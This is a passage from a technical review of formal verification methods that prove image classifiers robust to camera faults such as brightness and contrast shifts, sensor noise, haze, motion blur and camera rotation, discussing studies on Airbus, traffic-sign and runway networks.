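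For contrast, the new layer computes m + c(x − m), where x is the original pixel value, m is a mean pixel value, here 0.2585, and c is the free input. At c = 0.5, a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.58 and a dark one of 0.1 becomes 0.18, so both move towards the mean. Verifiers generally cannot handle a product of two free inputs, such as c and x, so the photograph has to be built into the weights, and each photograph needs its own extended network. Elboher and colleagues saw no immediate way to add noise. Applying noise n after the contrast change would avoid a product of free inputs, because m + c(x − m) + n is linear in c and n when the photograph is fixed.

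Mohapatra and colleagues introduced such layers in 2019 in a tool called Semantify-NN, which covers hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. For one traffic-sign network, converting lightness changes into a separate range for each pixel guaranteed correct answers only for shifts of up to 0.005 on average. Adding the layer raised this to 0.134, and splitting the parameter's range into parts raised it further to 0.332. A search found failures at shifts of 0.365 on average, so the guaranteed range could not have been much larger.

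The method is less efficient for rotation. Verifiers that use linear bounds can prove a network correct on a set of images in one pass only if it is also correct on every weighted average of those images. The average of two rotated 3s can look like an 8, so Mohapatra and colleagues had to divide the angles into many small ranges. Brightness does not have this problem, because averaging two versions of an image within a brightness range gives another version in that range.

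Their brightness layer also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, as a camera does. It uses two ReLUs to replace each changed value z with max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). The formulas of Elboher and colleagues have no such limit, so a pixel of 0.8 shifted by 0.5 becomes 1.3. The widest brightness proofs therefore do not cover an overexposed photograph with saturated areas.

Neither formula alone describes a wrong exposure time, which multiplies the light. Unless the pixel saturates, an exposure 1.5 times the correct length turns its value x into 1.5x. In the study's terms, this is a contrast factor of 1.5 plus a brightness shift of 0.5 × 0.2585, or about 0.13. Elboher and colleagues tested contrast and brightness separately and left the combination for future work, although Mohapatra and colleagues had already verified the two together.

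### Haze on speed signs

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, used Marabou to verify haze. In their formula

x′ = (1 − p)·x + p·h,

h is the colour of the haze and p its density, from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing visible but haze). They gave Marabou this formula as extra constraints instead of building a layer, with the same effect. The formula matches the earlier one for fog with a single distance for the whole picture, which is reasonable for a close-up of one sign.

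The pictures were German speed-limit signs, at 32 by 32 pixels and in colour. For 30 signs and two small networks, A and B, Paterson and colleagues found the lowest haze density that changes the answer, and the smallest L-infinity change that does so. Three of the signs show how poorly the two measures agree:

| Sign | Pixel change, A | Pixel change, B | Haze, A | Haze, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
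| No. 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| No. 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On sign 4, B withstands larger pixel changes but A withstands more haze. On the other two signs, the networks tie on pixel changes, but one tolerates much more haze. The pixel-change values are so small that the ties may partly reflect the step size of the search. Even so, an engineer choosing a network for hazy conditions would learn little from the pixel-change results.

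A high haze threshold can also be misleading. In a larger sampled test, the networks seemed to recognize one of the seven speed limits through almost any amount of haze, because they gave that answer even for a picture of plain haze.

For all 30 signs, ordinary testing found the same haze thresholds as the proofs. But it missed a failure on a photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network misclassified the truck as a car at a haze density of 0.07 and still did at 0.15. It was correct again at 0.18, then wrong from 0.365. The tester searched by halving, starting at a density of 0.5 and then trying 0.25. Because the network was correct at 0.25, the search skipped all lower densities and reported a threshold of 0.365.

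A verifier can safely halve the range because it checks every density from 0 up to the chosen limit. A property that fails on one range therefore also fails on any wider range. For example, a counterexample at 0.07 is also a counterexample for the range up to 0.25.

### Sparing the verifier most of the queries

Elboher and colleagues used this monotonicity to make a large set of queries practical to run. Their pictures come from an Airbus project that filmed from aircraft on 400 flights over two years. They cut out squares of 224 by 224 pixels around objects, and the classifier received greyscale versions shrunk to 32 by 32. It chose between "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" and "negative" (no object), and was right on 1,145 of 1,342 test images, or 85.3%. Airbus does not intend to use this network in a product. A complete system would also need a component that finds the objects and cuts out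 the squares, and a camera fault might make that component fail before the classifier does.

For each of the 1,145 images, the researchers combined noise limits of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 with brightness limits of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Excluding the pair in which both limits are 0, this makes 29 queries per image and 33,205 in total. They allowed the verifier more than six hours per query.

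A smaller, invented grid shows how they saved queries. The search starts at the highest noise and lowest brightness, and the numbers mark the verifier's runs.

| | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.2 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.15 | fails (run 1) | fails | fails | fails |
| Noise 0.10 | proved (run 2) | fails (run 3) | fails | fails |
| Noise 0.05 | proved | proved | proved (run 4) | fails (run 5) |

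Run 1 finds a counterexample, which also applies to every wider brightness range in its row, so the search moves down. Run 2 gives a proof, which also covers the lower noise below it, so the search moves right. Run 3 finds a counterexample, which settles the rest of its row. The search then bisects the three cells left in the bottom row, starting with the middle one. Run 4 gives a proof for that cell, which also covers the cell to its left, and run 5 settles the last cell. The search fills all 12 cells in five runs, 58% fewer than running a query for each cell.

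The border between proved and failed cells forms a staircase, and the search only has to test cells along it. If the verifier always returned an answer, a 100 by 100 grid would need at most about 200 runs instead of 10,000. A timeout gives no information about other cells, so it causes extra runs.

On the real grid, the researchers ran the verifier 13,231 times, about 12 times per image, and deduced the other 59% of the answers. For changes in contrast, they used binary search over nine ranges, from ±10% to ±90%, which avoided 62% of the queries.

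### The proved shares

The table gives the results for one perturbation at a time. The brightness and noise figures exclude 48 images that took more than 80 hours to analyze.

| Perturbation | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast, up to ±10% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast, up to ±50% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
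| Contrast, up to ±90% | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |

The brightness and contrast results are nearly complete because the verifier had to search only one parameter. Certified accuracy is lower than the proved shares because it also counts as failures the images that the classifier gets wrong before any change is applied. Across all 1,342 test images, it is 71% for brightness shifts up to 0.5, 63% for contrast changes up to ±50% and 18% for noise up to 0.05.

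The widest contrast range includes c = 0.1, which turns the picture almost uniformly grey. Some of the 241 images proved for this range may have been proved only because they belong to the class the network assigns to grey, as with the hazy speed sign. A breakdown by class would show whether they do.

For noise up to 0.05, about half of the queries ended without an answer. The study's main chart shows only the proved share, so undecided images look the same as failures. The classifier could be robust on anywhere from 21% to 70% of the images at this noise level.

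The verifier found counterexamples for more images when noise and brightness were combined than with either alone. It found them for 325 images with noise up to 0.05, 109 with brightness up to 0.4, and 533 with both. At least 99 images therefore have a known failure only when the two are combined.

### Worst-case noise and camera noise

The study defines noise as an L-infinity ball, in which each pixel can change independently by up to a set radius. A radius of 0.05 includes all brightness shifts of up to 0.05. It also includes contrast changes of up to ±5%, since these alter no pixel by more than 0.04. Any classifier is therefore at least as vulnerable to this noise as to those brightness and contrast changes. The finding that noise was worst follows from these definitions and is not specific to the Airbus network.

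Sensor noise is also mostly random, while the verifier looks for the most harmful pattern. To see how much this matters, suppose a linear classifier multiplies half of the 1,024 pixels by +1 and the other half by −1 and adds the results, and that the correct class leads by 30.

- The worst pattern changes every pixel by 0.05 in the harmful direction. The lead falls by 1,024 × 0.05 = 51, and the answer changes.
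- Random noise, drawn evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 for each pixel, mostly cancels out. The lead typically moves by about 0.9, so it would take a fluctuation of more than 30 standard deviations to change the answer.
- A brightness shift of 0.05 cancels out exactly, and the lead stays at 30.

All three changes have the same limit per pixel, but only the worst pattern does any harm. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a general version of this in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If the border between two classes is nearly flat, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer, where d is the number of pixels and size is measured by the L2 norm. For 1,024 pixels the factor is about 32. It drops to about 10 if someone can pick the worst change within a space spanned by ten random directions.

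*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found a large gap between the effects of attacks and random noise on a real network. The network, a ResNet-18, correctly classified 94.85% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Standard attacks, which search for a small change that causes an error, reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, it kept 97.6% of its correct answers.

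Under random noise, however, the same network still kept only 76% of its correct answers at a limit of 0.08 and 62% at 0.1. Training on attacked images raised the 62% to 97% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 84%. These numbers come from a different network and cannot be applied to the Airbus classifier, but they show that a model's failure to withstand attacks is a poor guide to how it handles random noise.

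The ball also leaves out much camera noise, because random noise has no fixed limit. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the pixels change by more than 0.05, and practically every noisy picture lies outside the ball. The standard deviation can be at most 0.0125 if all 1,024 pixels are to stay within the limit in about 94% of pictures.

That is less restrictive than it sounds, because the Airbus pictures were shrunk. If each of the 1,024 pixels averages a 7-by-7 block of original pixels, independent noise falls by a factor of seven. A standard deviation of 0.0125 then corresponds to almost 0.09 in the original pixels. By the square-root rule for shot noise, a mid-grey pixel that catches only 100 photons has noise of 0.05. For the 235 images with a proof at 0.05, the guarantee therefore covers quite heavy sensor noise most of the time. Averaging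 would remove less of the noise that has passed through the camera's image processing, because that noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

The noise result shows that at least 325 images have a harmful pattern within 0.05. This matters if someone might tamper with the image, or if a fixed defect resembled such a pattern. The result does not show how often a working camera would cause an error.

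Elboher and colleagues find it reassuring that the classifier copes better with changes in brightness and contrast than with noise, because lighting at an airport is unpredictable, whereas engineers can reduce sensor noise through processing and camera monitoring. The point about lighting is reasonable, and the brightness proofs support it within the limits of their formula. But the study did not measure the effect of random noise, which would have been easy. Testing 3,000 random noise patterns on each of the 1,145 images would take about 3.4 million runs of a very small network. If the noise levels came from measurements of the actual camera, the test would show how well the classifier handles the noise it would meet during taxiing.

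### Larger images

Elboher and colleagues planned to verify larger Airbus networks with sharper images, and to use a version of Marabou that outputs proofs a separate program can check. No follow-up on this classifier seems to have appeared. Verifiers have since improved, and α,β-CROWN now supports convolutional networks and transformers and runs on graphics processors. It might settle some of the 537 images that Marabou left undecided at a noise limit of 0.05.

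Image size remains a limit. Durand and colleagues trained a runway classifier in 2026 and still shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. At the Airbus study's scale, a person 14 pixels wide in the original square is 2 pixels wide in the image that the proof covers. A network that took the full square as input could use much more detail, but it would need a separate proof.

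## Motion blur: proofs with adjustable blur kernels

Motion blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so a verifier needs a different description of it than of a change in brightness or contrast, which alters each pixel separately. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that attackers can fool vision models with natural-looking motion blur, and warned that unintended blur threatens them too. Paterson and colleagues, who proved results for haze, could only test blur on samples. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) then found a way to prove robustness to blur within minutes, even for a network with 11.7 million parameters. Except for very short blurs, however, most of the images their proofs cover are ones that a steadily moving camera would not produce.

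### Convolution

A kernel is a small grid of weights. To blur a picture, a program centres the kernel on each pixel in turn, multiplies every pixel under it by the matching weight and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution. For an image I and a kernel K, the new value of the pixel in row i and column j is

(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] · K[k, l],

where k and l run from −1 to 1 for a 3 by 3 kernel. Here is a small patch of an image, with the kernel for motion blur at 45 degrees next to it:

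```
  image patch           kernel
0.1  0.2  0.9        0    0   1/3
0.1  0.3  0.8        0   1/3   0
0.3  0.7  0.9       1/3   0    0
```

Only three weights are nonzero, so the middle pixel changes from 0.3 to (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. A moving camera has the same effect because the pixel collects light from three points in the scene while the shutter is open. Each weight is the share of the exposure time during which the pixel collects light from one of those points. The weights add up to 1, so an evenly lit wall keeps its brightness.

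A 3 by 3 box blur kernel gives all nine pixels a weight of 1/9. A sharpening kernel gives the middle pixel a weight of 2 and its four direct neighbours a weight of −1/4 each, which exaggerates the differences between the middle pixel and those neighbours.

### Bounds for every kernel at once

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022), in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, wanted a single proof to cover every kernel of a given size. If a kernel's weights are never negative and add up to 1, each new pixel value is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it lies between the neighbourhood's minimum and maximum (0.1 and 0.9 in the patch above). Their method calculates a separate range for each pixel this way and gives the ranges to an ordinary verifier, as if the pixels were noisy.

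A successful proof would cover blur in any direction and defocus. It would even cover a shift of the whole picture by one pixel, because a kernel with a single 1 beside its centre moves the image. The range for an individual pixel cannot be narrower, because a kernel with its single 1 on the darkest neighbour produces exactly the minimum.

The ranges are too loose because they let every pixel use a different kernel. If any kernel with the weights a, b and c blurs the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 from the first section, the third pixel becomes c and the fourth becomes b + c, so the fourth cannot be darker than the third. But the method lets both pixels vary independently between 0 and 1. The verifier must therefore also check the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, which has a stripe at the edge that no blur could produce.

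Thin shapes can make a proof impossible. If a white pen stroke on a black background is one or two pixels wide, every pixel in it has a black neighbour, so its minimum permitted value is black. A completely black image is then permitted for both a thin 1 and a thin 7. No classifier can give both answers for the same image, so at least one of the proofs must fail, however good the network and the verifier are.

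Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried the method on small networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At best they obtained proofs for 30% of the correctly classified images. Most networks did worse as the kernels grew, but the smallest digit network did not. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed suggest it had never learned fine detail, in which case it was robust only because it ignored much of the image.

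The low proof rate does not show their conclusion that all the networks are sensitive to convolution, because their verifier was incomplete and the ranges contain many images that no kernel produces.

### One number for the strength of the blur

Brückner and Lomuscio, who work at Imperial College London and the company Safe Intelligence, gave up this generality. They choose one kind of blur and let a single number z set its strength, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full blur. Each weight in the kernel follows a straight line, p(z) = a·z + b, so its values at z = 0 and z = 1 determine a and b. The 45-degree kernel has three kinds of entry:

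- The centre falls from 1 to 1/3, so b = 1, a = −2/3 and p(z) = 1 − 2z/3.
- The other two entries on the diagonal rise from 0 to 1/3, so b = 0, a = 1/3 and p(z) = z/3.
- The remaining six entries are 0 at both ends and stay at 0.

The complete kernel is therefore

```
 0       0      z/3
 0    1 − 2z/3   0
z/3      0       0
```

Its weights add up to 1 for every z, so the brightness of an even surface never changes.

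The verifier does not have to carry out a convolution with an unknown kernel. We can write the kernel as K(z) = A·z + B, where A holds the slopes and B the values at z = 0. Because convolution is linear,

I ∗ K(z) = (I ∗ A)·z + I ∗ B.

The photograph, A and B are all known, so standard software can perform the two convolutions on the right before verification starts. For the middle pixel of the patch, I ∗ A is 0.9/3 − 2 × 0.3/3 + 0.3/3 = 0.2. B is the "no change" kernel here, so I ∗ B is the original photograph, and its value at that pixel is 0.3. The pixel's value is therefore 0.3 + 0.2z, which gives 0.3 for the sharp picture and 0.5 for the full blur, as before. A kernel with m adjustable numbers needs m + 1 convolutions.

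These formulas make up an extra first layer like the one for brightness in the Airbus study, with z as its only input. Part of the idea had appeared by 2017, when *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* noted that its verifier could handle convolutions of the original image if the resulting set of images had flat sides, and that splitting the range of the inputs might help.

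Splitting the input range helps most when there is only one input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If they all vary independently, halving the range of one leaves the other 3,071 as wide as before, and halving every range creates 2^3072 cases. When z is the only input, halving its range halves the range of every pixel. Ten rounds of halving produce at most 1,024 pieces, and within each piece the pixel in the example varies by only 0.0002 instead of 0.2. Over such a short range, most ReLUs stay either active or inactive, so the verifier's bounds are nearly exact. The verifier can stop splitting a piece once its bounds are tight enough for a proof.

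### Results for four sets of networks

Brückner and Lomuscio used the verifier Venus on four sets of networks. The first contained three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. The second and third contained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 from the annual verification competition. The fourth was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They tested box blur, sharpening and motion blur in four directions, with kernels 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide. For each kernel they let z range from 0 to an upper limit of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

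The table shows how many of 50 photographs have a proof for ResNet18 that covers the full range of z from 0 to 1. ResNet18 classified all 50 correctly before blurring. The verifier found a counterexample for every photograph without a proof.

| Kernel width | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion, 0° | Motion, 45° | Motion, 90° | Motion, 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
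| 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| 7 | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

With z limited to 0.2, they proved for each kernel that between 44 and 47 photographs withstood the blur. Every range starts at 0, so the results also show roughly where failures begin. For nine-pixel horizontal blur, the number of proofs fell from 45 to 41, 34, 23 and 19 as the limit on z rose. The drop from 34 to 23 means that 11 photographs withstand every strength up to 0.6 but fail somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

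Sharpening did much less harm than blur, probably because it emphasises edges while blur removes information. A nine-pixel kernel covers more than a quarter of the width of these small pictures, and Brückner and Lomuscio call a full box blur of that size substantial. Some counterexamples may therefore be pictures that people could not recognise either, and it would be unfair to count those against the network. The Airbus researchers shrank their pictures by a factor of seven, so even a three-pixel kernel covers about 21 pixels in the original. That is longer than the 12-pixel smear of the road sign in the first section, so the first row may matter most for such a system.

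The verifier settled all 11,400 queries for the MNIST networks and ResNet18. ResNet18 queries took one to five minutes on average, depending on the kernel. By contrast, about half of the Airbus queries for noise up to 0.05 ended without an answer, although that network had only about 8,000 ReLUs. The number of free inputs can evidently matter more than the size of the network. Brückner and Lomuscio also found that the kernel's size and strength affected the proof rate much more than the network's size did.

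They then applied the method of Mziou-Sallami and Adjed to the same networks. It produced no proofs in 788 queries, even with 3 by 3 kernels. The verifier found counterexamples in 784 cases and ran out of time in four, so most of the failures came from the loose ranges rather than a lack of computing time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which tries to cover all kernels in one query, while the new one needs a separate query for each kind of blur. However, the older method's broader guarantee is useful only if it can be proved.

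### Does the direction matter?

On the MNIST networks, blur direction seemed to make a large difference. With nine-pixel kernels at full strength, Brückner and Lomuscio proved 36 of 45 cases for vertical blur (90 degrees) and 26 for horizontal blur, but only 16 at 45 degrees and 13 at 135 degrees. They concluded that the networks were much more vulnerable to diagonal shake.

Part of the difference comes from the length of the blur. Nine pixels along a diagonal span 1.4 times the distance of nine pixels in a row. It is fairer to compare the seven-pixel diagonal kernels, which span about 8.5 pixel widths, with the nine-pixel straight ones, which span 8. This gives 30 proofs at 45 degrees, 22 at 135 degrees, 26 for horizontal blur and 36 for vertical blur. The disadvantage at 45 degrees disappears, but vertical blur is still the easiest, perhaps because many digits consist of upright strokes,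 which vertical blur smears along their own length.

For ResNet18, the same comparison gives 21, 19, 19 and 17, with no clear effect of direction. The MNIST result is still a good reason to test several directions. A camera on a rough road may shake mostly up and down, and a test with only horizontal blur could miss a weakness to vertical blur.

### Strength is not length

Brückner and Lomuscio present their method as the first to verify robustness against specific perturbations such as camera shake. That claim depends on what the values of z between 0 and 1 represent. If P is the kernel for the full blur, the image at strength z is

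(1 − z)·I + z·(I ∗ P).

At z = 0.5 it is the average of a sharp copy and a blurred one. A shorter exposure instead produces a shorter smear.

When a horizontal blur of nine pixels is applied to a point of light at z = 0.5, the centre pixel keeps about 56% of the light and each of the other eight receives about 5.6%. If we instead halve the exposure time of a steadily moving camera, the light covers a path of 4.5 pixels. The middle three pixels then receive about 22% each, and one more on either side receives about 17%. Steady movement therefore would not produce the blur at z = 0.5, which would suit a camera that stays still for half the exposure and sweeps across all nine pixels during the other half. A sudden jolt might do something similar.

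A proof for the nine-pixel kernel covers the sharp picture, the full nine-pixel blur and the mixtures between them. A network could pass on all of these and still fail on an ordinary five-pixel blur. The two ends of the range don't require a verifier, because each is a single picture and can be checked by running the network on it.

The three-pixel kernel is an exception. If a camera moves steadily over a distance of L pixels, with L between 1 and 3, the centre pixel receives 1/L of the light and each neighbour (L − 1)/(2L). These are exactly the weights that the adjustable kernel has at

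z = 3(L − 1)/(2L).

At z = 0.5, for example, L is 1.5, so half the strength is half the length. The first row of the table therefore supports a claim about steady camera movement. For 42 of the 50 photographs, no horizontal blur of up to three pixels changes ResNet18's answer. The sample is small, so the true share for similar photographs could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

The same mathematics could cover longer blurs if the kernel moved from the three-pixel blur to the five-pixel blur, then from five to seven and from seven to nine, instead of starting from the sharp picture each time. The mixtures between two neighbouring lengths are again exactly the steady blurs of the lengths in between. With the original three-pixel query, this would take four queries per photograph and direction, each with one input. Brückner and Lomuscio did not run the three additional queries, although their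 theorem allows them.

Other researchers already vary the length of the blur they simulate. *PRISM3D* (2026), a method for reconstructing 3D scenes from blurred images, creates increasing blur by averaging 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 consecutive frames from a burst. Averaging more frames imitates a longer exposure, including any change in the camera's speed or direction during that time.

Brückner and Lomuscio also simplify by using one kernel for the whole picture. A camera that twists around its viewing direction blurs the corners more than the centre, and nearby objects can blur more than distant ones. *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (2026), which restores damaged images, simulates camera shake with 25 different kernels so that the blur varies across the picture. A verifier could handle such varying blur with little extra computation, because pixel values would still change linearly with z.

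Second, the method blurs a finished picture, whereas in a real camera the blur happens before the sensor caps bright values. Suppose a headlight is nine times as bright as the sensor can record, so its pixel saturates at 1. If the camera moves by nine pixels during the exposure, the headlight leaves a streak of fully bright pixels. Blurring the finished picture gives each pixel in the streak a brightness of only 1/9. A proof based on that faint streak would not apply to night driving.

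### Freeing the weights

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the adjustable kernels for different reasons: all the weights have to change together, and proofs for blur at 0 and 45 degrees do not cover blur at 30 degrees. The paper's tool, VeriDou, gives each weight its own range and can add independent noise to every pixel. To cover the directions from 0 to 45 degrees with a 5 by 5 kernel, it lets 11 weights vary, which are the ones a line would cross as it turned through those angles.

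They compared three sets of permitted images on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two datasets with more classes. The table shows their results for 300 queries about horizontal blur, each run on the verifier α,β-CROWN with a 30-second limit.

| Permitted changes | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate range for each weight | 135 | 120 | 45 |
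| Separate ranges, and noise up to 0.04 on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

Duong and colleagues take the increase in counterexamples as a warning against overconfidence in the narrower proofs. The warning is reasonable for anyone who treats a proof for one kernel as a proof for blur in general. But allowing more changes to the image will naturally produce more counterexamples, and the earlier proofs remain valid for the images they cover.

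Many of the new images also differ in brightness from the originals, because the free weights need not add up to 1. In the 5 by 5 example, each of the 11 weights can reach 1/5, so together they can more than double the picture's brightness. Some counterexamples may therefore result more from brightness than from blur. Duong and colleagues report that the counterexamples still look similar to the originals, but an image can look similar without being one that a shaking camera could produce. They could keep the brightness constant by setting the centre weight to 1 minus the sum of the others, and the blur would still fit into a linear first layer.

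Combining blur with noise makes sense because a camera's exposure control trades one for the other. But VeriDou's noise, like the Airbus study's, is the worst-case pattern within a limit rather than random sensor noise.

### Training a network for the proof

The verifier settled every ResNet18 query, so proving more photographs robust would require changing the network rather than improving the verifier. The usual remedy is to train on blurred pictures, which can reduce errors but gives no guarantee. Certified training makes the verifier's calculation part of training. For each training image, it calculates bounds on the network's scores over all permitted changes, then adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst case the bounds allow.

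*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) applies certified training to blur and related filters. The motivation is camera shake during operation, since even slight blur can cause failures in critical applications.

The standard tool for calculating the bounds is interval bound propagation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. It represents the possible values at each point in the network by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constant terms b turns these into

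μ′ = W·μ + b and r′ = |W|·r,

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to the two ends of each range. This takes only a little more work than running the network normally, so a trainer can repeat it for millions of images.

Interval bound propagation is fast because it treats each value separately, like the crude bound in the previous section. If two pixels change as 0.3 + 0.2z and 0.9 − 0.2z, their sum is always 1.2, but the method gives it a range from 1.0 to 1.4. The network would then learn to tolerate a variation that this blur cannot cause. Combining the blur layer with the network's first layer before calculating the range fixes this example, but ranges can become too wide again after the first ReLUs.

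Certified training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, because weights that keep the intervals narrow also make it harder for the network to separate classes that look alike. Accuracy could fall less for blur with one adjustable strength than for noise, since the network has to withstand far fewer versions of each image, but loose intervals could offset part of that advantage.

Whether certified training is worthwhile depends on how often frames are blurred. Suppose it raises accuracy on blurred frames from 50% to 70% but lowers accuracy on clean frames from 90% to 85%. If one frame in a hundred is blurred, then in every 10,000 frames the network makes about 20 fewer errors on blurred frames but 495 more on clean ones. The gains and losses balance when one frame in five is blurred. A carmaker might still accept the extra errors if blur tends to occur when accurate vision matters most,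 such as during an emergency manoeuvre on a rough road.

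## A displaced or rotated camera: proofs for a runway visibility classifier

Brightness shifts and adjustable blur kernels suit a verifier because each pixel's value changes linearly as the fault grows. A camera turning in its mount causes nonlinear changes, because the scene slides across the sensor and each pixel's value rises and falls with the part of the scene it records. When Durand and colleagues simulated a 10-degree turn on a photograph of a traffic sign, one pixel went from black to white to grey.

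They work at Safe Intelligence and at Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis. Their 2026 method bounds such curves with straight lines so that a verifier can work with them. They applied it to a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is in view, and could prove very little about it. The method's own tolerance may be part of the reason, because a movement of 10 cm barely changes the picture.

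### From the camera's angle to a pixel's value

Two pictures of a scene from different viewpoints generally have no simple transformation between them, as the MIT textbook chapter *Homographies* explains. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones and can hide them. The exceptions are a flat scene and a camera that only rotates. In both cases a homography relates the two pictures. This is a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge, as the edges of a runway do. Its formula is

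H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹,

where K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t its displacement, n the direction the flat surface faces and d the distance to it. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula.

For a sideways turn (yaw) by an angle ψ, let f be the focal length in pixels, and let a pixel lie a pixels to the right of the image centre and b below it. After the turn, it shows what was originally at

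a₀ = f·(f·sin ψ + a·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ)

b₀ = f·b / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ).

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a turn of one degree, the pixel at a = 200 and b = 100 shows what was at 218.2 and 100.4 in the original picture, a horizontal shift of about 18 pixels. For a pixel 600 to the right of the centre, the shift is 24 pixels, so the picture stretches as well as shifts.

The position (218.2, 100.4) lies between four original pixels, so the program averages them, giving the closest the most weight. Whenever the position crosses into the next group of four, the slope of the pixel's value can change abruptly. This pixel crosses about 18 columns in one degree, so its curve can have 18 corners or more. A single extra layer of the kind that worked for brightness and blur cannot reproduce such a curve.

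### Straight lines around a jagged curve

Durand and colleagues build on Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, who handled changes within the picture plane, such as rotation and scaling. The procedure for each pixel is:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a number of sample angles.
2. Fit a straight line just below the samples and another just above them.
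3. Work out how far the curve could cross each line between the samples.
4. Move each line outwards by that amount.

The guarantee depends on the third step, which uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose the lower line touches the curve at two samples 0.1 degrees apart, and the gap between line and curve can change by at most 2 per degree. The curve can then dip at most 0.1 below the line between the samples, because it has 0.05 degrees to fall and 0.05 to return. If a new sample halfway between them shows no dip, the largest possible dip is halved to 0.05. Four halvings in all bring it below 0.01, the tolerance that Durand and colleagues used. The program then lowers the line by 0.01, which keeps it at or below the curve at every angle in the range, including those between samples.

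The program finds the constant by multiplying the pixel's fastest movement, which follows from the yaw formula, by the steepest change in brightness along the way, then adding the slope of the line. If the constant is too small, the line may not hold and the proof is invalid. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected such a mistake by adding the line's slope, which the code had left out. It is unclear whether the correction changed any results.

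They use two lines on each side so that each limit can bend once. The verifier takes the angle as its only free parameter and keeps every pixel between its lines at that angle. This links the pixels' values much better than a separate fixed range for each pixel would, but each pixel can still vary independently within its narrow band, so the set under test includes some pictures that no camera angle produces.

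### Digits, objects and traffic signs

Durand and colleagues tested six movements on networks from the annual verification competition, using 100 pictures from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of pictures with a proof.

| Movement | Range | Digits | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (around the viewing direction) | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
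| Yaw (sideways) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

For yaw on the digits, the proved share was 76% with turns of up to 1 degree. It fell to 68%, 57%, 41% and 25% as the limit rose to 5 degrees, and was zero at 10 degrees. Each range covers only one direction, but a bracket can bend either way, so an applicant for certification would need a second set of proofs.

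Durand and colleagues point out that roll simply rotates the picture and sideways movement slants it, changes that training often includes. The distance the pixels move probably matters too. These small pictures come without camera data, so the researchers had to assume a focal length. They found that their yaw formula breaks down at 72 degrees and above, which implies a focal length of about 1.5 times the picture's width. At that focal length, 5 degrees of yaw shifts a picture of a digit 28 pixels wide by almost four pixels, while 5 degrees of roll moves a pixel in the middle of an edge by only 1.2, so equal angles are not equally severe.

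The effect of moving a camera by one metre depends on its distance from the flat surface. Raising a level camera from 10 to 11 metres above the ground stretches the picture vertically by 10%, but raising it from 100 to 101 metres stretches it by only 1%. For a handwritten digit, the researchers choose the distance, so these results are useful for comparing networks but not for setting a tolerance for a real camera mount.

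### Why a missing proof is not a failure

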